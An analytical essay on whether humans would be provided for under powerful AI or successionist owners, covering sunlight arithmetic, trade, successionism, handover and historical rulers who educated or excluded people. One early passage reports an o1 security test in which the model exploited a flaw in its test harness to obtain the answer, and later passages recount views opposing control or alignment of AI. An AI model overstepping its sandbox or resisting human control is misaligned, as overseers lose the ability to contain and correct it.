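Yudkowsky wrote his essay on sunlight in reply to accelerationists. He imagines a machine that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

The gap could let through much more sunlight than the one part in 2.2 billion that Yudkowsky allows. Because Earth moves, a shell that did not turn with it would need an opening all the way round the orbit, which would let through about one part in 24,000 of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune is $7 million, instead of $77. But a machine that gave humans no weight would refuse to leave either gap.

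Humans might not earn enough through trade to buy their sunlight, though some people think they could. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the theory and works through an example in which the less productive country saves five hours of labour out of fifty. But the theory does not guarantee that a trader will earn enough to live on. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but owners sent many to the glue factory because their work was worth less than their hay.

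Others expect AIs to respect human property because AIs will do business under existing laws, and because an AI that helped seize human property would set a precedent that stronger AIs could use against it. This protection would work only while AIs feared one another. They might also agree on a rule that dispossessed only humans.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why a machine would want all the sunlight rather than a modest amount. He cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The software o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing system and launched a new copy of the software in a way that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems rewards this kind of persistence, and that a company with an easygoing AI would replace it with a more profitable one. His evidence supports persistence better than unlimited appetite,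 since Stockfish, the chess program he also uses as an example, tries to keep every pawn only until the game ends.

### Human owners

The argument from training does not apply to a human owner, whose values come from his upbringing and biology. In the earlier experiments, many people would pay to help a stranger. A commenter on *on eating the sun* thinks that if humanity stayed in power, it would dismantle the Sun only for a very bad reason, such as a fanatical dictatorship, because most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies. But even a human without great ambitions could tell his machines to pursue a goal without limit, and they might do so more thoroughly than he intended.

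Yudkowsky also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping eight billion people alive takes 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Anyone who wanted people to live could therefore sustain them with far less than a galaxy's energy. This is more encouraging if the owners of that energy are human than if they are machines.

Even an owner who took *Astronomical Waste* literally might not think people used much energy, as long as they lived frugally. Bostrom's estimates imply that a computer could run a human mind on about 38 watts of a star's output, so the energy a human body uses would power fewer than three digital minds. Growing food for that body would take far more energy. But all the sunlight that reaches Earth could power more than half a million digital minds for every person now living there. The owner would therefore have much less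 reason to deny people bare survival than to deny them a planet.

A little kindness would help people less under such an owner than under one who gets less from each extra dollar he spends on himself. The owner in the saving example gave each stranger a billionth of what he spent on himself, so his gifts grew with his fortune. Suppose instead that an owner values every dollar spent on his goal equally, but also cares slightly about other people, who each benefit less from each extra dollar. He gives each person money until the next dollar would do more for his goal, which might happen at $3 a year. That figure would stay the same if he were a trillion times richer. People would live well only if machines made goods so cheap that $3 a year bought a good life.

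Moral uncertainty could give a controller a stronger reason to provide for people now alive. Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to moral views that are easy to satisfy, since nobody can be confident which view is right. A controller who was 99% sure of his maximizing doctrine could set aside 1% for the view that people now alive come first, which would be plenty to provide for them. But if he multiplied each view's probability by the number of lives at stake, he would give almost everything to the maximizing doctrine. He would also favor it if he felt completely certain, as fanatics tend to.

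A side constraint is a rule that forbids an act however much good it would do. A side constraint against killing and theft would stop Häggström's president and protect people who owned land or shares. But the philosopher Robert Nozick, who named side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), did not think they obliged anyone to feed the poor. If a few owners already held all the productive wealth, they could respect everyone else's rights and still let them starve. To prevent that, the rule would have to include a duty to provide, or at least some limit on how much one person may own.

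Trade between a maximizer and an ordinary person looks more promising, because they want different things. Forethought imagines a bargain in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get every other galaxy they can reach, so that both sides get nearly everything they want. Two maximizers with different goals would find it harder to agree, because the same resources can't serve both goals. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals may also do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

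People can trade only if they have something the other side wants. A maximizer might promise everyone a comfortable life on Earth in return for their votes or their consent to his plans for other galaxies. He would have no reason to do so once he could carry out those plans without them. Bargaining can also invite threats, since someone who knows what his opponent most values can demand concessions in return for not destroying it. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people who made their bargain while the owners still needed their agreement.

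## Technologists who welcome the replacement of humanity by AI

Some people who work on AI believe it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity altogether, a view called successionism. Someone who wants the universe to hold as many happy minds as possible, for example, has no particular reason to want those minds to be human. Successionism could be a reason to withhold cheap benefits, because a successionist who controlled most of the world's resources might want to spend them on the AI successors instead of on people.

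### Inevitable, acceptable, conditional or obligatory

Successionists' claims vary widely in strength. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. A researcher at a major AI company told the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), that it would be all right if humans did not survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they learn from human writing.

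The cosmologist Martin Rees attaches the condition that the AIs be conscious. The full title of Daniel Faggella's interview with him, *Martin Rees*, continues "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Faggella is an AI market researcher who runs a podcast and a series of events on what should come after humanity. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe something similar, writes that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

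People can also expect replacement and dislike the idea. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this possibility was "unfortunately" looking more likely. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has no further role, as Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*.

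Transhumanists, by contrast, want to enhance humans, for example with brain implants, much longer lives or minds copied into computers. They usually hope that some version of humanity will continue. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that ordinary people would fare no better under this plan, because enhanced "posthumans" would find them useless and a drain on finite resources, and they would soon die out. Torres concedes that someone can want posthumans and ordinary humans to coexist, but thinks it implausible that they would. This prediction about how the powerful treat people they don't need is the opposite of the one in the cheap-sharing argument.

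### The case for a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for succession by comparing it to parenthood. In 1987, he predicted that machines would surpass everything we know and that we could take pride in them as descendants (Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). He later called them "mind children" and thought people should give them every advantage. Most parents expect to die before their children and don't regard this as a tragedy, even if the children grow up with values their parents find strange.

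In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that no government or organization directs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four claims, but the first is open to question as an obstacle to coordination, since people can agree on limits without a world government. In September 2026, Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, endorsed Dario Amodei's call for the leading AI companies to slow down. President Trump dismissed the call as a conspiracy to benefit China, so Sutton may yet be right on that point.

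Sutton welcomes succession because he ranks designed intelligence with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. Inevitability alone would not be a reason to welcome it. He argues that designers who understood how a mind worked could change it deliberately, whereas parents make new minds without understanding them. He thinks it is up to us whether we see AIs as our offspring or as strangers. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Patel replied that someone in tsarist Russia who wanted change should have asked what kind before supporting a revolution. He added that treating AIs as family would not make it safe to give them power, since the Nazis were human too.

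The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we can give future generations a much better world with a comparatively small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks engineers may one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including the capacity for much better lives than ours. If so, he concludes, humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to those beings.

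This argument depends on whether creating a happy being counts as doing good. Those who think morality is about improving the lives of people who exist, or who will exist anyway, can answer that an artificial being nobody creates is not missing anything. On their view, Shiller's proposal would do harm without any benefit to offset it.

Faggella wants AI to take over only if it is a "worthy successor", which he defines as one so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why we would refuse to pass the flame to a better torch. According to Kylie Robison, who reported on one of his events for Wired in 2025, he requires the successor to be conscious and able to evolve and generate new kinds of experience. He also warned the audience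 at that event that the current race to build AI is reckless.

Scott Alexander sets conditions of his own in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He cares about whether the successors would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. He points out that any AI would study physics if that helped it reach its goals, but it might have no use for music.

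### Objections and replies

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks why the idea spreads rather than whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could destroy humanity, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad. If they believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir, they can see themselves as heroes and have less to grieve over. Kulveit expects this belief to be most tempting to those closest to the most advanced AI.

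One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. The objection is fair if Kulveit's account is meant as a refutation, because a comforting belief can be true. The account is still a reason to be wary when successionism flatters the people who find it convincing.

Kulveit answers successionists more directly in an appendix. He argues that even if some future handover would be desirable, we might not be happy with the successor we are likely to get by default. He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight, since some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights.

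Samuel objects on humanist grounds that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which an AI could matter more than we do. A successionist can reply that a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life would have value to it. Samuel's argument therefore better supports the claim that people may refuse to give up their place than the claim that AIs' interests don't count. She doesn't want humanity to stay as it is, though, and finds Pope Leo XIV's call to "remain profoundly human" inadequate because humans have always changed themselves.

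In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery objects to AI replacing humanity on the basis of attachment. She would prefer our actual descendants to spread across the planets, even if this happened more slowly and produced less total well-being than if AIs did it. Some readers asked why, if she approves of apes evolving into humans, she wouldn't also approve of an accurate but much faster simulation of such a process. This argument is weaker for an AI that engineers design from scratch, because it would not descend from anyone, even in simulation.

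The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) asks in *Handing over humanity* where the consent of most of humanity comes in when people in San Francisco discuss giving control to AI. Kulveit thinks that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Sutton told Patel that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or how states are run, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But people's lack of power is a poor reason to take away the power they still have, and building a successor without asking them would be at least as aggressive. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which, taken strictly, would let anyone who objected refuse.

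Rees and Faggella welcome replacement only on the condition that the AIs are conscious, so doubts about AI consciousness are a serious problem for them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that AI is unlikely to become truly conscious on its current trajectory. If he is right and machines replaced us anyway, nobody would be left to enjoy the universe, which successionists of this kind would also regard as a catastrophe.

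Some people doubt that AI systems can be conscious because they lack autopoiesis, the property living things have of continually building and maintaining themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that engineers could design AI systems with this property, and he describes a very simple one. He also doesn't see why consciousness should require it. But his example would not show that such a machine felt anything, and scientists have no agreed test for that. A mistake about AI consciousness would also be impossible to correct once humans were gone.

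Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, suggests a different kind of successor in Faggella's interview *Joe Carlsmith*. He describes a wiser civilization that uses AI tools to think more clearly and do better philosophy. It could still decide to create successors later, when it knew more about minds. Even an impatient successionist could accept the delay for Bostrom's reason, that safety matters more than speed.

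Sutton would probably object to the word "tools". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position and suggested that they might eventually assert their place as our successors. If AIs turned out to be conscious, Carlsmith's civilization would have to give them some standing of their own.

### How far the view has spread

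In 2025 Faggella held two symposia called Worthy Successor. About a hundred people came to the first, in a San Francisco mansion in June. The second was an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. Samuel reports that its attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape US government policy on AI. The organizers let her in on condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

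Not everyone attended as a supporter of AI replacing humanity. Samuel was there as a journalist, and Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The guests also disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, and a biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, though he expected only a select group of people to make the transition.

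Samuel calls the view highly influential, but some of her evidence supports this only loosely. Marc Andreessen listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints", though he also insists in his manifesto that humans will always be the masters of technology. Altman once told the movement's founder "you cannot outaccelerate me", a boast about speed that doesn't address whether humanity should survive.

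She also reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for siding with humans. The story is best known from Musk's own account of the private conversation, and Page became his rival in AI. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* adds separate evidence of Page's general outlook: the physicist Max Tegmark recalls him arguing at Musk's birthday party that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Both accounts are memories of informal talk, and Page may have been arguing partly for fun.

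Musk's position has become less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the AI critic Gary Marcus called this terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he still has concerns about AI safety.

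Commentators also often cite the investor Peter Thiel, because he hesitated at length in 2025 when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. But he eventually answered "Yes", then described people changing their hearts, minds and bodies, which is a transhumanist hope. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the whole exchange.

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would welcome replacement. In the largest survey of their expectations, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers how likely various outcomes were. The questionnaire gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so the answers could not have identified anyone who disagreed with that description. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those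 who do are in "stations of great influence". Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better took its place, though successionism does not seem common to her.

Many more people seem to support what critics call handover, in which humanity survives but lets a benevolent AI direct its future. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this. The estimate is only Teslo's impression, and prominent people at AI companies reject the idea. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists Amodei and Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI among them, but complains that the companies have no good alternative plan. Counting supporters of handover as successionists would greatly exaggerate how many people are content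 to see humanity disappear. Under handover, as Teslo describes it, people would be "comfortably maintained", so its supporters are mostly relying on the AI to share a small part of its resources with people.

### From the belief to an empty plate

None of these successionists proposes letting people go hungry. Their belief would lead a controller to do so only if he drew further conclusions from it, and he could reject any of them.

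He might first decide that human welfare counts for very little. Faggella imagines a being that is above man "as man is above rodents", and most people feel no duty to feed rats. But successionism does not require him to value human welfare so little. The argument against speciesism is that a mind's worth should not depend on what it is made of, and an owner who accepted this could care as much about a person as about a comparable machine. Even if he gave human welfare little weight, that may be enough for him to help people, as it was for the slightly kind controller in the earlier example.

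He would also have to begrudge people the resources they use. Torres expects posthumans to do so, and Shiller's argument for extinction depends on freeing resources for beings with better lives. A person's body runs on about 100 watts, so if crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. By Bostrom's estimates, that is enough for about 260 digital minds. An owner who counted every mind equally and wanted as many as possible would choose the 260 minds over the one person. Yet feeding everyone now alive would take only about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. An owner who wanted a flourishing machine civilization, rather than the largest possible one, would give up very little by feeding them.

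Finally, he might resist rules that put humans first. Samuel describes successionists who think it wrong even to align AI with human values, and Sutton, in the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, opposes centralized control of AI based on fear or safety. A law that reserved part of the machines' output for humans would openly favour one species, so a successionist might call it bigotry. In the decision rule, this objection would make s negative. This step is the most speculative, because Sutton objects to controlling AIs, not to feeding people, and the first objection doesn't imply the second.

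Some successionists want humans to be treated well. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes Sutton as saying that AI and human flourishing could both come from decentralized cooperation. Moravec went further in his book *Robot* (1999) and suggested taxing fully automated companies to support the human population. He thought people could arrange a comfortable retirement this way and build tame superintelligences to look after them "for a while".

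A successionist who really gave up power would no longer control what people received, however kind his intentions. That would depend on the AI's goals and on whether any arrangement like Moravec's could still bind it. Musk recently repeated his prediction that humans will become "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes. Most owners feed their Labradors well but also decide whether they may breed, so humans in that position might be well provided for without being free to have children.

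Shiller's premise that replacement must require comparatively little sacrifice from existing people rules out starving them, but it protects people not yet born much less. The gentlest way to bring about extinction would be to support everyone now alive for the rest of their lives and discourage them from having children. This would be far cheaper than supporting humanity indefinitely, because the expense would end in about a century. A successionist controller could therefore be generous to every living person, perhaps on condition that they had no children, and still refuse to share anything with a next generation.

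## When the wish to reshape people leads rulers to provide

Unlike successionists, who hope for better beings to replace humans, missionaries, revolutionaries and kings have more often hoped for better humans. Some of them taught or gave medical care to people whom a merely selfish ruler would have ignored. In the decision rule, their wish for literate or healthy people is a large positive s. Several of them acted in poor countries, so they did not need abundance in order to provide.

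### Literacy campaigns in Russia and Cuba

In December 1919, during a civil war, Lenin's government ordered every illiterate person aged 8 to 50 to learn to read and write, in Russian or in their own language. Lenin held that an illiterate person stands outside politics, and his party wanted people who could read its newspapers. Among people aged 9 to 49, censuses recorded 28% literacy in 1897, 57% in 1926 and 87% in 1939. Among women, literacy rose from 17% to 82% between 1897 and 1939. Not all of this rise was due to the Bolsheviks, since literacy was already increasing under the tsars. The censuses also counted people who could barely read as literate.

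The Soviet government made primary school compulsory in 1930, but two years later it took grain from starving peasants. It also took the vote from priests, former traders and prosperous peasants. These people often lost their ration cards as well, and many schools expelled their children despite the government's wish to educate the masses.

In 1961 Cuba's revolutionary government sent about 100,000 young volunteers to live with families, mostly in the countryside, and teach them to read. The 1953 census had found 24% of people illiterate. By the end of 1961 the government reported that it had taught 707,000 people and cut the rate to 3.9%. The standard was low, roughly first-grade level. The primers also taught learners about land reform and the quarrel with the United States, and learners finished by writing a letter to Fidel Castro.

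About half of Cuba's 6,000 doctors emigrated after the revolution, but the government trained replacements and sent new graduates to the villages. Infant deaths fell from nearly 40 per 1,000 births around 1960 to between four and five in the early 2010s. The economists Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell argued in 2018 that doctors with targets to meet had recorded some newborn deaths as stillbirths and pressured women into abortions. They thought an official rate of just under six should have been between seven and eleven, which is still low for such a poor country. The wish to remake Cubans also led the government to send gay men, Jehovah's Witnesses and others to labour camps for re-education from 1965 to 1968.

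### Iranian women after 1979

The clerics who took power in Iran in 1979 made women wear the veil and removed female judges. According to MERIP's *Devices and Desires* (1994), they also lowered the minimum marriage age and let the family planning programme collapse. Yet women's literacy kept rising. The table's figures for 1966 and 1976 come from a University of Arizona chart (2023), and those for 1986 come from Encyclopaedia Iranica.

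| Literate women and girls | 1966 | 1976 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 38% | 56% | 65% |
| Countryside | 4% | 17% | 36% |
| Whole country | 18% | 36% | 52% |

The national rate rose slightly faster in the Shah's last decade than in the decade that included the revolution. Between those decades, the gain fell from 17 percentage points to 9 in towns but grew from 13 to 19 in the countryside. The new government ran adult literacy classes and brought roads, electricity and clean water to the villages. It also separated boys and girls at school. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's birth control policy sent birthrate tumbling* (2012), even the most conservative families could then send their daughters without fearing for the family's honour. The economist Djavad Salehi-Isfahani told the newspaper that the clerics had unintentionally helped to empower women.

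Women's share of university students took longer to rise. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Education xxvi. Women's Education in the Pahlavi Period and After* records that women were 28% of students in 1976, and their share was about the same in the early 1990s. Women later overtook men, and the Middle East Institute reports that they at one point made up more than 55% of first-year students. The Iran Primer's *Protest Context* puts women's enrolment in higher education at 3% in 1978 and 57% in 2020.

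Smaller families allowed parents to spend more on each child. In 1989 Iran's government reversed its policy and began promoting birth control in the villages. By 2005, the average rural woman was having about two children, down from about eight in the mid-1980s, according to *Family planning and fertility decline in rural Iran* (2010). Many conservative leaders had earlier called contraceptives a Western plot to limit the number of Muslims. The reversal shows that a doctrinal objection that looks permanent can give way within a decade.

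The government offered women education without equality. *The Reproduction of Gender Inequality in Muslim Societies* (1990) found from the 1986 census that women were disadvantaged in the labour market. In 2012, 36 universities closed 77 courses to women. Education was also conditional on veiling. Amnesty International, quoted in The Iran Primer, reports that some women have lost access to education and jobs because of the veiling laws.

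### Mission schools

The missionaries who gave hungry Irish children food along with scripture lessons belonged to a worldwide movement that built schools to win converts. Woodberry (2012), in *The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy*, argues that Protestant missionaries were crucial in spurring mass education. They wanted everyone to read the Bible in their own language, including women and the poor, whom European elites had long resisted educating. Colonial officials and settlers lacked this motive, and by Woodberry's account most of them wanted a small local elite that they could control, and manual training for everyone else.

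*Missions, Education and Conversion in Colonial Africa* (Meier zu Selhausen, 2019) reports that missions supplied most of the schooling in colonial Africa. Britain let in missions of every denomination, while France restricted them and relied on a few state schools. In 1938, primary enrolment averaged 19% in British colonies and 6% in French ones. Much of the gap arose because Britain held richer territories with fewer Muslims, who generally rejected Christian schools. In West Africa, enrolment averaged 5–6% in both empires.

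The missions paid for only part of this schooling. In Uganda, Europeans made up barely 3% of the Protestant mission workforce in 1904, and in 1924 school fees and church collections came to twice the colonial government's grants. Zeal made schooling cheap partly because converts taught for low pay and their neighbours gave money and labour.

It is harder to say whether mission schools still affect education. Woodberry (2015), in *How Missionaries Have Quietly Transformed the World*, reports that countries that had one more Protestant missionary per 10,000 people ninety years earlier average 1.5 more years of schooling. But Jedwab, Meier zu Selhausen and Moradi (2022), in *The Economics of Missionary Expansion*, found that missionaries went first to healthier, richer and more accessible places, which might have had better schools today without them. The atlases used in most such studies also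 leave out about 90% of missions, mainly those run by Africans. *When selection trumps persistence* used a census of mission stations in South Africa's Cape Colony in 1849. About 150 years later, residents of mission districts have more education than others, but the advantage disappears after accounting for who settled at the missions and where.

Comparisons across colonial borders are more convincing. In 1900 British officials drew a straight line across Nigeria and banned missions north of it. By 2009, people just south of the line were 56% more likely to have finished secondary school than members of the same ethnic group just north of it. Britain and France also divided the German colony of Togoland. In the south, where only the British allowed missionaries, people born between 1930 and 1954 on the British side had three more years of schooling than those on the French side. In the north,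 where both powers kept missionaries out, people on the British side had no advantage in schooling. This suggests that missions, rather than British rule, increased schooling in the south, although northerners may also have wanted Christian schools less.

Woodberry's best-known claim, that missions explain about half the variation in democracy outside the West, has held up less well. *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy* (2020) repeated his analysis with 26 other measures of democracy and a longer period, and found no significant relationship. That result does not affect the evidence on schooling.

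Religious rivalry was the reason for some of the schools. The Catholic Church built excellent ones in Ireland, India and the United States, where it competed with Protestants, but not in Spain, Italy or Mexico, where it had little competition. A single faith in full control might therefore provide less education than several faiths competing for converts.

Missionaries also taught only what served their purpose. They gave girls basic literacy and prepared them for marriage and motherhood, and few pupils of either sex went beyond primary school. In the African countries that Meier zu Selhausen examines, the literacy gap between men and women generally widened during the mission era. It narrowed after governments took over the schools.

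### Schools for obedient subjects

Governments have also educated the poor because they feared them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, author of *Raised to Obey* (2024), used enrolment records from more than 100 countries, some going back to the 1820s, to ask whether democracy had spread primary schooling. In Europe and Latin America, central governments began to fund, run or regulate primary schools on average 107 years before their countries became democracies. This timing conflicts with the usual theory that poor people demand schools once they can vote.

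In countries that democratized, about 70% of children were already in primary school just before the transition. Primary enrolment then rose no faster than in countries that remained autocratic. Paglayan argues that this was because the typical new voter already had access to a primary school and so had more to gain from a secondary one. Democracy did expand primary schooling in countries where most people had lacked it, but these were only about a quarter of the countries that democratized.

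In 1763 Frederick II of Prussia made schooling compulsory in the countryside. He wanted teachers to educate children "far enough that they neither steal nor murder", but worried that peasants who learned too much would leave for the cities. According to Paglayan, quoted in Econlib's *Obedience School*, the king's advisers proposed a separate rural curriculum that would be worthless to anyone seeking a job in town.

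Paglayan thinks elites funded mass schooling when violence within their countries had frightened them. To test this, she looked at 40 European and Latin American countries and compared those that had civil wars with those that did not. Twelve of the wars took place under non-democratic governments. In those cases, an average of 20% of children had been in primary school before the war. Within twenty years of the outbreak, enrolment was about 11 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Banking crises had no such effect.

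She studies Chile most closely, where the mining province of Atacama led a revolt in 1859. President Manuel Montt had barely mentioned primary schools in his previous two annual speeches to Congress. A month after the war, he blamed the "evil passions and ignorance of the masses" and called for a national system of schools. Congress passed the law in 1860. The government built schools mainly in Atacama and did little in neighbouring Coquimbo, which also depended on mining but had been easy to subdue. The government does not seem to have been buying off the rebels, because they wanted the Church out of politics and the new schools taught Catholic doctrine and obedience.

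Twelve wars are a small sample, and countries change in many ways after a civil war. Enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* presents the United States as an exception, because most white men there could vote before mass schooling began, and the Civil War did not lead to central control of schools. But Paglayan's argument does not require every country to fit, and her evidence shows that many rulers who did not depend on voters still paid to teach the poor.

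How much the poor gained from this schooling is less certain. Across countries, Paglayan finds almost no correlation (0.07) between young people's years of schooling and their math scores. A ruler who wants docile subjects can fill classrooms without teaching much, so enrolment figures may greatly overstate B.

### Welfare for the national community

Nazi Germany provided generously for those it accepted as members of the *Volksgemeinschaft*, or national community. From 1933, newlyweds could borrow up to 1,000 marks without interest, and the state cancelled a quarter of the debt for each child. To qualify, couples had to satisfy officials about their race and hereditary health, and at first the wife had to give up her job. The party's welfare organization ran kindergartens and advice centres for mothers. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, said in 1938 that the aim was to have a healthy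 people that could prevail in the world, rather than to feed the hungry.

Jews could not get these benefits. Doctors sterilized about 400,000 people, and from 1939 the regime murdered at least 200,000 disabled and psychiatric patients. It selected them using forms that recorded what work each patient could do. During the war, officials gave bombed-out German families furniture and clothes stolen from deported Jews. They also took food from occupied Soviet territory, where German planners expected tens of millions of people to starve.

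In *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (2005), the historian Götz Aly argued that the Nazi regime bought the loyalty of ordinary Germans with plunder. The historian Adam Tooze objected that Aly had left out most of the government's borrowing and that Germans themselves bore most of the cost of the war. The dispute matters for cheap sharing because a rich enough ruler would not need to steal furniture or grain. But the Nazis had excluded Jews from German welfare years before the war, for reasons other than saving money.

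### Which doctrines provide

People acting on a doctrine tend to provide for those they regard as redeemable. A missionary thought anyone could be saved, and Castro's volunteers thought any peasant could become a revolutionary. Nazi doctrine held that Jews were Jews by blood and that no learning, service or baptism could bring them into the community. The Khmer Rouge told the new people to reform but never trusted that they had, so when it came to being fed, the new people were little better off than if they had been judged irredeemable.

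Rulers' willingness to provide a benefit also depends on whether the benefit itself conflicts with their doctrine. Protestantism required people to read, but American slave owners, many of them Protestants, feared what enslaved people might do if they could read. Some objections apply only to how a benefit is provided. Iran's clerics disliked mixed classrooms and could solve the problem by teaching girls and boys separately, whereas the Taliban also distrust what older girls would study.

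Many rulers provided benefits because they needed healthy and literate people. Stalin's planners needed skilled workers, and mining companies in the Belgian Congo paid for schools partly because European staff were expensive. If machines did the work, these reasons would disappear. The Nazi selection forms show how dangerous their disappearance could be under a doctrine of valuing people for their usefulness.

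Frederick II ruled a farming country and wanted schools to produce order more than skills, so he would still have had a use for them if machines had ploughed the fields. But he would have lost that reason once his subjects could no longer threaten him.

The missionaries' reason for helping people doesn't depend on whether those people can work or rebel, because the missionaries believed that every soul mattered. But they taught reading mainly so that people could read scripture, and a machine can recite scripture to someone who can't read. A ruler who wanted only a pious population might feed, house and preach to everyone for centuries without opening another school.

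## How automation changes the cost of conditions and bans

A machine that can recite scripture to everyone can also check whether they listen. Checking how people live used to take many officials, and some refused. Early one Sunday in January 1963, welfare workers in Alameda County, California, searched the homes of mothers on benefits for men who might be supporting them. The county fired Benny Parrish, a social worker, for refusing to take part. In 1967 the state's supreme court ruled that the raids were unconstitutional and that he should get his job back. Software could look for such men by comparing the overnight locations of phones, without needing any social worker to take part.

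### The falling cost of blocking

A controller blocks other people's help when the harm he sees in the benefit, −(wB + s), exceeds the cost of blocking that help, b. This cost is the expense of watching people and acting on what they do, plus the expected cost of resistance, such as riots, strikes and desertion.

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. If each employee earned $50,000, an invented figure, their salaries would cost about $280 a year for each person watched, not counting payments to informers. The table compares this with software that does the same work for $5. The cost of resistance is also invented. The two controllers are from the earlier example. The punitive one would pay up to $50 per person to stop others from helping, and the doctrinal one would pay up to $150.

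| | Human officers | Software, revolt possible | Software, revolt impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and acting | $280 | $5 | $5 |
| Expected resistance | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Total cost (b) | $380 | $105 | $5 |
| Punitive controller blocks? | No | No | Yes |
| Doctrinal controller blocks? | No | Yes | Yes |

Technology also helps people get round a ban. Afghan girls already study online in secret, and a phone that could run a good AI tutor offline would be harder for the authorities to find than a classroom. But a government can ban the equipment. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) describes an Iranian law of October 2025 that makes it a crime to own an unlicensed satellite internet device such as Starlink. An owner can face the death penalty if a court considers them an "enemy agent". Food and medicine are harder to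 smuggle than lessons, so cheap surveillance is probably a greater threat to the supply of banned food and medicine.

When benefits cost little to provide, a thrifty controller has less reason to check whether recipients meet his conditions. If 3% of 1,000 recipients don't qualify and each costs $5 a year to support, removing them saves $150 a year, so he should spend no more than 15 cents a person each year on checking.

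### Veiling and surveillance in Iran

Iran's police use cameras to enforce compulsory veiling. When a camera records an unveiled woman in a car, the police text a warning to the car's owner. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2023) gives police figures for the two months from mid-April 2023: almost a million warnings, 133,174 orders to take a car off the road temporarily, 2,000 confiscations and more than 4,000 referrals to the courts. The police had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to frighten women, but Amnesty International (2024) later put the number of confiscated cars in the tens of thousands.

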